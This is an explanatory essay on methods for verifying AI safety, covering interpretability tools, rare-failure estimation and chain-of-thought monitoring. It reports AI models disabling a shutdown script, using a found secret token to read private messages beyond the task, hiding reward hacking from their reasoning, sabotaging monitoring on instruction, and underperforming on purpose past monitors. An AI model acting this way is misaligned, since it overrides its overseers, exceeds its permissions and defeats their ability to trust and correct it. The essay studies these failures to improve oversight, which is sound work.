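A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the score measures how closely one list of numbers matches another, not whether the words between them are true. The two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE went up. The finished NLAs show little sign of this, since their descriptions worked almost as well after the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

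A more serious problem is that the verbaliser is a capable language model and can add plausible guesses. A false guess doesn't lower its score if the reconstructor doesn't use it, and the descriptions do contain false statements about the text. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing true ones worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell which individual claims were true. The score also weights all variation in the activations equally, so if a hidden objective accounted for 0.5% of the variation, a description could leave it out and lose only half a percentage point of FVE.

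The best evidence that the descriptions capture something real comes from steering. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and rhymed it with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect.

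The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this objection. The prompt implied that the model would earn a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers much more often than after a random push. The edit didn't specify which number to write, so the description had apparently captured something that the choice depended on. But the model's behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

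NLAs can suggest explanations that nobody thought to ask about, and they may pick up information that a linear probe would miss because it isn't encoded linearly. But they are slow. Describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token conversation takes about five million tokens of text.

### Proofs from the weights

With all these tools, a researcher looks at particular inputs and hopes that others are similar. The strictest way of looking inside would instead use the model's weights to derive a statement about every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* did this for one-layer transformers with about 8,300 parameters, whose task was to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

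There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them takes around 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 models. To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the models do the task. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, regardless of order, and the model copies the number with the most weight. A proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers and can derive a bound for the rest. This takes about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer than running every input, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that uses more of the mechanism takes about two million operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

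The guarantee gets weaker because the account of the mechanism is incomplete. The weights also contain small irregularities that the researchers couldn't explain, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way, though in reality they mostly don't. An average model fails on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, but the 95.3% proof can't rule out as many as 790,000 failures. *Compact Proofs* warns that these worst-case errors grow quickly as they pass through more components, which is a problem for models with dozens of layers.

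Ordinary testing would estimate the accuracy better than the proof does. Ten thousand random inputs would put it at 99.92%, give or take about 0.06 percentage points. The proof's advantages are that its bound is certain and that it tests the explanation itself. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for testing explanations, since an accurate and simple explanation should yield a tight bound from a short proof.

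### Estimating failures too rare to sample

ARC now aims for good estimates instead of certainty. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers that predict text and code. They chose output tokens that each model produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and measured the true rates with 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

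Wu and Hilton's most successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an output occurs on one input in a million, always because of a certain token. If the tester makes that token 10,000 times more common, the output appears about 655 times in 65,536 runs. Counting each appearance as 1/10,000 recovers the true rate of one in a million. They used gradients to find which tokens to favour, much as an attacker uses them to search for a jailbreak.

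The other approach is based on activations. In its better version, the researchers save the final activation from each run, split it into two uncorrelated parts, and assume the parts are independent. They can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and count how many would produce the rare output. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. White-box access clearly helped, most of all in finding inputs on which the model actually produced the output.

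Wu and Hilton still think methods that use the activations are more promising, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. But anyone who knows how the function works can estimate that the probability of that output is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Newer search methods have the same problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into stages, so that one chance in a million might become six steps of one in ten, but the search still has to find an input that causes the event.

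The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Competing with sampling* explains how knowledge of a model's structure could improve on sampling. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure rates applies here too, because the calculation is wrong if the conditions aren't independent. ARC answers that the reason for treating them as independent has to come from the model's structure. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones.

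A single neuron's average output is easy to calculate without running it. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum inside then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from running the neuron on 10,000 random samples would typically be off by 0.03. In a deep network, the inputs to later layers don't follow exact bell curves, so the method also has to track how they deviate.

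Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights. Their estimates were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic, and sometimes matched it with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage grew for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, with the arithmetic of a million samples the method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%. (It often took longer in practice, because the researchers hadn't optimised the code.)

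But these networks had random weights and had learned nothing. Training creates specific deviations from the bell curve that the method doesn't track. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes attempts on tiny trained networks that have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights, compared with sampling |
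|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | An open challenge |

In the smallest network, the researchers could see that for some inputs the two numbers received weights that differed by about 1 part in 2,000. The network therefore errs only when the numbers are almost equal, and the size of that difference in weights gives the error rate. In the network with 432 parameters, compared with billions in a language model, they understood what five of the 16 neurons do, including one that keeps track of the largest number so far. They couldn't turn that understanding into a competitive estimate, and ARC would regard doing so as a major breakthrough.

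ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for. An explanation might be as large and unreadable as the network, and a program would use it to calculate the estimate. ARC also plans to collect these explanations while a model trains, partly because finished weights could in principle be scrambled beyond analysis. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model couldn't collect them during training.

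A program that estimates the probability of harm also needs a definition of harm. ARC suggests using a detector built from other language models, but acknowledges that a smarter model could fool it. The estimate also depends on which inputs it covers, as test results do. Wu and Hilton propose a range of inputs so broad that anything a user might send has at least a tiny probability. If realistic requests were only one in a trillion of these inputs, sampling would almost never reach them, but an estimate accurate at that scale could still reveal a model that misbehaves only in real use. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident.

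Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He is confident that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding it is not much harder than training the network. He still considers the research worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

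## The case for judging by behaviour

A developer who must decide now whether to release a model has to do so without a complete explanation of how it works. Defenders of output tests argue that the developer doesn't need one, because people can trust a process based on its record without understanding how it works.

### Trust without an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without being sure why it stabilises mood. They relied on experience with patients, which showed that the drugs worked. A convincing explanation, however, can be wrong. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because theory predicted that this would reduce recurrences, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

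Researchers check their theories of what goes on inside a model against its outputs. They test a deception probe on answers they know are deceptive, and judge a steering experiment by how the model's answers change. If internal findings get their credibility from outputs, it seems odd to treat outputs as the weaker evidence.

This view rests on reliabilism, according to which a reliable process is enough to justify a belief, even if nobody can explain the process. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it to medical AI. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, doctors have good reason to believe the next dose it gives. They can establish its reliability without following the computation, by comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking that the results don't depend on arbitrary modelling choices, and drawing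 on the record of earlier systems and the judgement of experts. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning across the sciences.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that looking inside only moves the problem, because a tool that explains an algorithm is itself an algorithm, and its users need a reason to believe its explanations. Natural language autoencoders, for example, use language models to explain a language model, and some of their statements are false. But users can find a reason to trust a tool by checking its record, without needing another tool to explain it. A probe that has caught 95% of known lies, with few false alarms, is a reliable process by Durán and Jongsma's definition. Reliabilism therefore favours whichever method has the better record, which could be internal inspection.

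In the main reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and time but not in another. They imagine an algorithm that rates cancers as more serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the algorithm overestimates the danger, and some patients have surgery they don't need. They also object that a recommended treatment may depend on a value judgement that neither doctor nor patient can examine, such as how much pain a longer life is worth.

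Véliz and colleagues also noted that Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary for reliability in one passage and unnecessary in another. Durán and Jongsma replied in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that reliabilism is a genuine alternative to transparency and doesn't require looking inside the algorithm.

The factory example is a good objection to relying on an old record, but a weaker one to judging by behaviour. Véliz and colleagues say that only a randomised trial would reveal the unnecessary surgery, and a randomised trial is an output test. A bigger weakness in the analogy with medicine is that a language model, unlike aspirin, can behave differently when its input looks like a test. A model's record is good evidence only if the tests resemble real use and provide some information about failures too rare to have happened yet.

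### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

If each test only passes or fails, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million tests with no failures. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring how close it came to producing a failure. They define a query's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the bad behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal even though *p* is one in a hundred for one and one in a billion for the other. Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest *p*, so the tester needs to predict how high *p* will get across many more queries than were tested.

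Jones and colleagues first turn each *p* into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, the largest values from most distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls along a straight line:

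ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one query in n will exceed:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has a *p* above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a *p* above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, when the number of queries grows tenfold. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will cause a failure about 1.7% of the time (10⁻¹·⁷⁸).

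Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Sampling enough answers to measure every *p* would have taken a lot of compute, so they mostly used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. An outside tester would need grey-box access to do this. They used only 900 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

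Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The log-normal method, a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure a developer who should be worried. The baseline underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

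The probability of a single sentence is a crude measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were then off by a factor of only about 1.5. They also tried 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job, to see whether any made the model seek power or resist shutdown in multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely choice, the forecast of the highest *p* was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the baseline.

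The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It no longer applies if users start asking new kinds of questions or attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to a billion takes six. The method also works only if near misses come before failures. If a model had a hidden trigger that never appeared in the tests, the ten highest scores would look ordinary.

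### Sampling from an unsafe copy

The expensive part of such a forecast is measuring *p* for each query. Angell and colleagues made this cheaper with importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton used to find rare inputs and which here finds rare answers. They steer a copy of the model along a direction in its activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample *k* answers from this unsafe copy and correct for the change:

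p ≈ (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of P_original(answer)/P_copy(answer).

If the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the copy gives it once in five, the answer will appear about 100 times in 500 samples from the copy. Each appearance counts as 1/2,000 of an appearance when estimating the original's rate. A tester who took 500 samples from the original instead would have a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

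If steering makes the copy too different from the original, the copy mostly writes harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give, and the estimate depends on a few lucky samples. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or let the original take over after the first few tokens. On 313 harmful requests, 1,000 samples from the copy generally gave the same estimates as 10,000 from the original. The method also worked for estimating flattery and made-up facts, each tested with 20 leading questions.

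The best method here for estimating a model's behaviour requires white-box access because it uses the model's internals, but it doesn't need a theory of how they work. The evidence is still the model's answers, which another language model judges, and that judge can make mistakes.

The estimates also showed how little a tester learns from one wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For a paraphrase about encouraging "xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers much sooner.

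Angell and colleagues used 30% of these paraphrases to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. That was a fairly easy test, because they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request must have had some in both parts. A developer can use this method to predict how a model will handle new wordings of known requests, but has less reason to trust the prediction for new kinds of requests.

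### Replaying real tasks

Developers can make tests resemble real use by building them from real tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra take over each conversation at the last turn. A language model simulated files, websites and other tools. A monitor, also a language model, then looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission.

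The monitor flagged 34 continuations by Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the models were equally prone to misbehave, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. The flagged cases can also reveal behaviour that few people writing test questions would have thought of. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

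OpenAI tested how realistic the simulation was by showing another model the original and simulated versions of a task and asking which was real. It chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. A better judge might have spotted more of the simulations. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every task in which Astra or its predecessor mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this would not exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without saying so.

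Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The absence of such flags in 54,218 tasks rules out only rates above about 1 in 18,000, and only for the ways OpenAI's staff use the model. The count also depends on OpenAI's production monitor, which reads the chain of thought as well as the actions. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did, some of the apparent improvement could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

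### Reading the chain of thought

Reading the chain of thought is the most important extension of output testing, because it can reveal why a model acted as it did. If a computer program fails a test, the cause might be a mistake or sabotage, and the code alone may not show which. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that models that reason in human language offer a rare opportunity, because a monitor can look for the intention to misbehave. They recommend using such monitoring alongside other methods, and warn that it will miss some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose the opportunity.

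Researchers can measure how much a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reveals about its behaviour. In one kind of test, they add a hint to the prompt, use many answers to establish whether the hint changed what the model does, and then check whether a monitor can correctly identify the effect. In a set of such tests, OpenAI found that monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors generally did better when the reasoning was longer.

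Training can make this evidence less reliable, however. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

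If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for mentions of hacking would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

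A developer can avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra is a more worrying case. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, yet the model's reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's. Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. Most of the difference in informativeness disappears when the two models' reasoning is equally long, but some remains. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did, so a monitor that read only the final answers did better than before.

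Astra can also control its reasoning much better. OpenAI gave its models instructions about their reasoning, for example to alternate between capital and small letters. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then gave the correct answer.

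This ability may not be new. Cheng points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning even better than current models do, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

A model that can control its written reasoning may still be unable to hide it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. If that is right, the reasoning should still be visible to a monitor whenever a task is too hard to do without it. But Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the tasks it can do this way may have become about ten times longer.

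The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links models' ability to work without written reasoning to better text prediction and to some changes in model design. It links their ability to control that reasoning to reinforcement learning and to training on other models' text. Both abilities are only indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

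Testers can still judge a model by its actions when those actions reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage simulated versions of the company's own systems, for example by disabling monitoring, and to hide the sabotage. Astra often got past monitors that had access only to its reasoning, but almost never got past a highly sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions. OpenAI's production monitoring system, which has to limit false alarms, sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent.

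Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, because a low score looks the same whether the model can't do the task or is holding back. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose, even monitors designed to detect this missed it. OpenAI is now looking into alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including monitors that read activations.

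## The case that internal inspection has blind spots

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies model internals, used to think that looking inside a model was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a model's processing is harder to fake than its answers. In May 2025 he called this argument an "isolated demand for rigor", because people who make it demand near-certainty from output tests without asking whether internal tools could provide it. He was writing about systems far more intelligent than people and doubted that either method could make them reliably safe, but most of his reasons also apply to today's models.

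Current tools miss features and explain only part of what a model does. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check the tools against, so researchers measure progress by substitutes of varying quality. Models also seem to combine clean, readable structure with many special cases and half-learned rules of thumb. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part, but he can't be sure. A capable model might also hide its internal states from inspectors. Even with better tools, it would be hard to prove that a model has no hidden objective, because nobody knows whether an inspector would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

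Nanda is more optimistic about using internal tools to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that inspection flags half of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 900. Of the 59 models flagged, 50 have a hidden objective, so being flagged raises the probability from 10% to 85%. Of the 941 models that pass, 50 also have one, so passing lowers the probability only to about 5%. A tool that found 99% of hidden objectives would lower it to about 0.1%, but nobody knows how often any tool finds objectives that nobody planted. In output tests, too, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

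In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. They were disappointed with progress in this work, including their own. They wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters today, which involves large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. They had also expected work on internals to be more rigorous than work on outputs, but no longer thought so.

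One of their own investigations needed no internal tools at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Internal methods were expensive to run on such a large model, so the researchers first read its chain of thought. It suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. (Some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted.)

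Reading the chain of thought may not work this well for much longer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on tools that could help within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. The decline of written reasoning makes these tools more urgent without making them more accurate.

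### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reconstructs an activation perfectly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of 329 SAEs for three open language models. A simple linear formula applied to the activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors, depending on the SAE, so the errors are not purely random noise.

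The predictable part shrinks as SAEs get larger, so it probably contains features that a larger SAE would learn. The rest stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of two Gemma models while the SAEs grew by several orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. New SAEs trained on this remainder reconstructed it poorly, and their features were harder to interpret. The model does use the remainder, however. When the researchers replaced the real activations with SAE reconstructions, the model predicted text less well, and the remainder contributed to this decline in proportion to its size.

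Larger SAEs also mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious with one SAE therefore gains little by repeating the search with a larger one.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so nobody can count how many an SAE has missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from features they had chosen. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined, on average, 20 of 3,200 features. The most common features appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They then trained four types of SAE, each set to the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

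All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as a good result. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the rarer half of the features (1,600) together account for less than 1% of the variance, so an SAE can miss all of them and still explain almost as much variance. A feature that responds to a rare trigger, which is what an auditor would be looking for, would be in that half.

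Artificial features with random directions may be harder to find than real ones, which probably have more structure. When every feature was equally common, the best SAE recovered 99.9% of them. But another type of SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance, so an auditor can't tell from a good reconstruction alone whether an SAE has found the features.

SAEs might also be the wrong tool. Researchers use them because networks seem to store overlapping features, but Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers have misread the classic evidence for this overlap. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy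 to interpret. If the same is true of language models, inspectors could study the neurons directly and avoid the errors of SAEs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, inspectors would still have to decide how many neurons to check before ruling anything out.

### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

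Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its features are easy to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to networks that couldn't have learned any concepts. They took Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size. Then they trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and the randomised models.

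Another language model wrote a description of each of 100 features per sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given texts with certain tokens marked, it then used the description to judge whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. For the larger models studied, its AUROC score was similar whether the weights were trained or random. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, and the score fell almost to the level of guessing.

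A random network can have readable features because text is full of structure. A rare word appears in only a few places, and even random weights turn it into much the same pattern each time. The SAE then finds a feature for that word, and the feature's description is correct. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks that the usual scores don't measure. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in the random ones they mostly continued to respond to one or a few.

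Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for real, trained models. In one experiment, they gave each feature a random direction and limited how far training could change it. Its cosine similarity to the starting direction had to stay above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of whether features can be used for precise edits. They could still learn quite a lot, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to adapt. But since they scored about the same as ordinary SAEs, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model actually uses.

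The random networks also show that information can be present in the activations without doing anything useful, since these networks are very bad at predicting text. The same can happen in a trained model. Suppose a model for screening job applications has two activations, *a* and *b*, where *a* measures the applicant's qualifications and *b* is 1 for men and −1 for women. If the model's decision depends only on *a*, a probe can read the applicant's gender from *b* with perfect accuracy, even though *b* doesn't affect the decision. An auditor who relied on the probe would report a bias that doesn't exist.

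Interventions can expose this kind of mistake, but their results depend on where the researcher intervenes. In the rhyming experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, replacing the activation with one for "mouse" had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6 but consistently worked in Claude Haiku 3.5. For Haiku, the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. One possible reason for the difference is that the description of Opus came from a layer that matters less for the rhyme.

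### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even when an explanation of a network passes every test, a different explanation may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could separately detect "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

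The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way to assign a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron while staying consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total, for a network that computes a single logical operation.

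In stricter tests, the researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that might hold the intermediate results. They changed the values in those neurons and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the neurons that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm. This casts doubt on whether steering experiments can show which explanation is true.

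The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number found by the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because each neuron was involved in more computations. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is unclear how many explanations would fit one.

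Having several explanations for the same model is a problem for verification if they predict different behaviour on inputs nobody has tested. "It refuses because forgery is harmful" and "it refuses because this looks like a test" can both fit every prompt an inspector has tried, yet they predict very different behaviour after release. An inspector can design an intervention to distinguish the two, but only after thinking of both. Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to accept multiple explanations as long as they make correct predictions. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results.

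In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda described a real language model whose weights researchers had edited so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. Later work showed that after a mention of the Eiffel Tower, the model would also say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. The edit had apparently added a new fact so strong that it overrode others, and it took an unusual question to reveal this.

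The same confusion could make a developer think that a model is safe to release. "Unlearning" methods are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead. The difference is serious if the weights are public, because disabling a mechanism that hides knowledge is much easier than teaching the model that knowledge again. Inspecting the neurons helped to show this, so internal inspection can still be useful despite its blind spots.

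### False statements about activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often natural language autoencoders (NLAs) make false statements by having Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims about the text in each description and check them against the text. A substantial share were wrong, and that share stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved.

The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one description wrongly listed the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as a source mentioned in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The researchers also compared the descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. These results support Anthropic's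 advice to look for recurring themes.

This advice is sensible, but it is based only on claims about the text, which anyone can check. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which the researchers couldn't check in the same way. An NLA might be less accurate about motives than about topics. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same model describes them all, so it may well repeat its mistakes.

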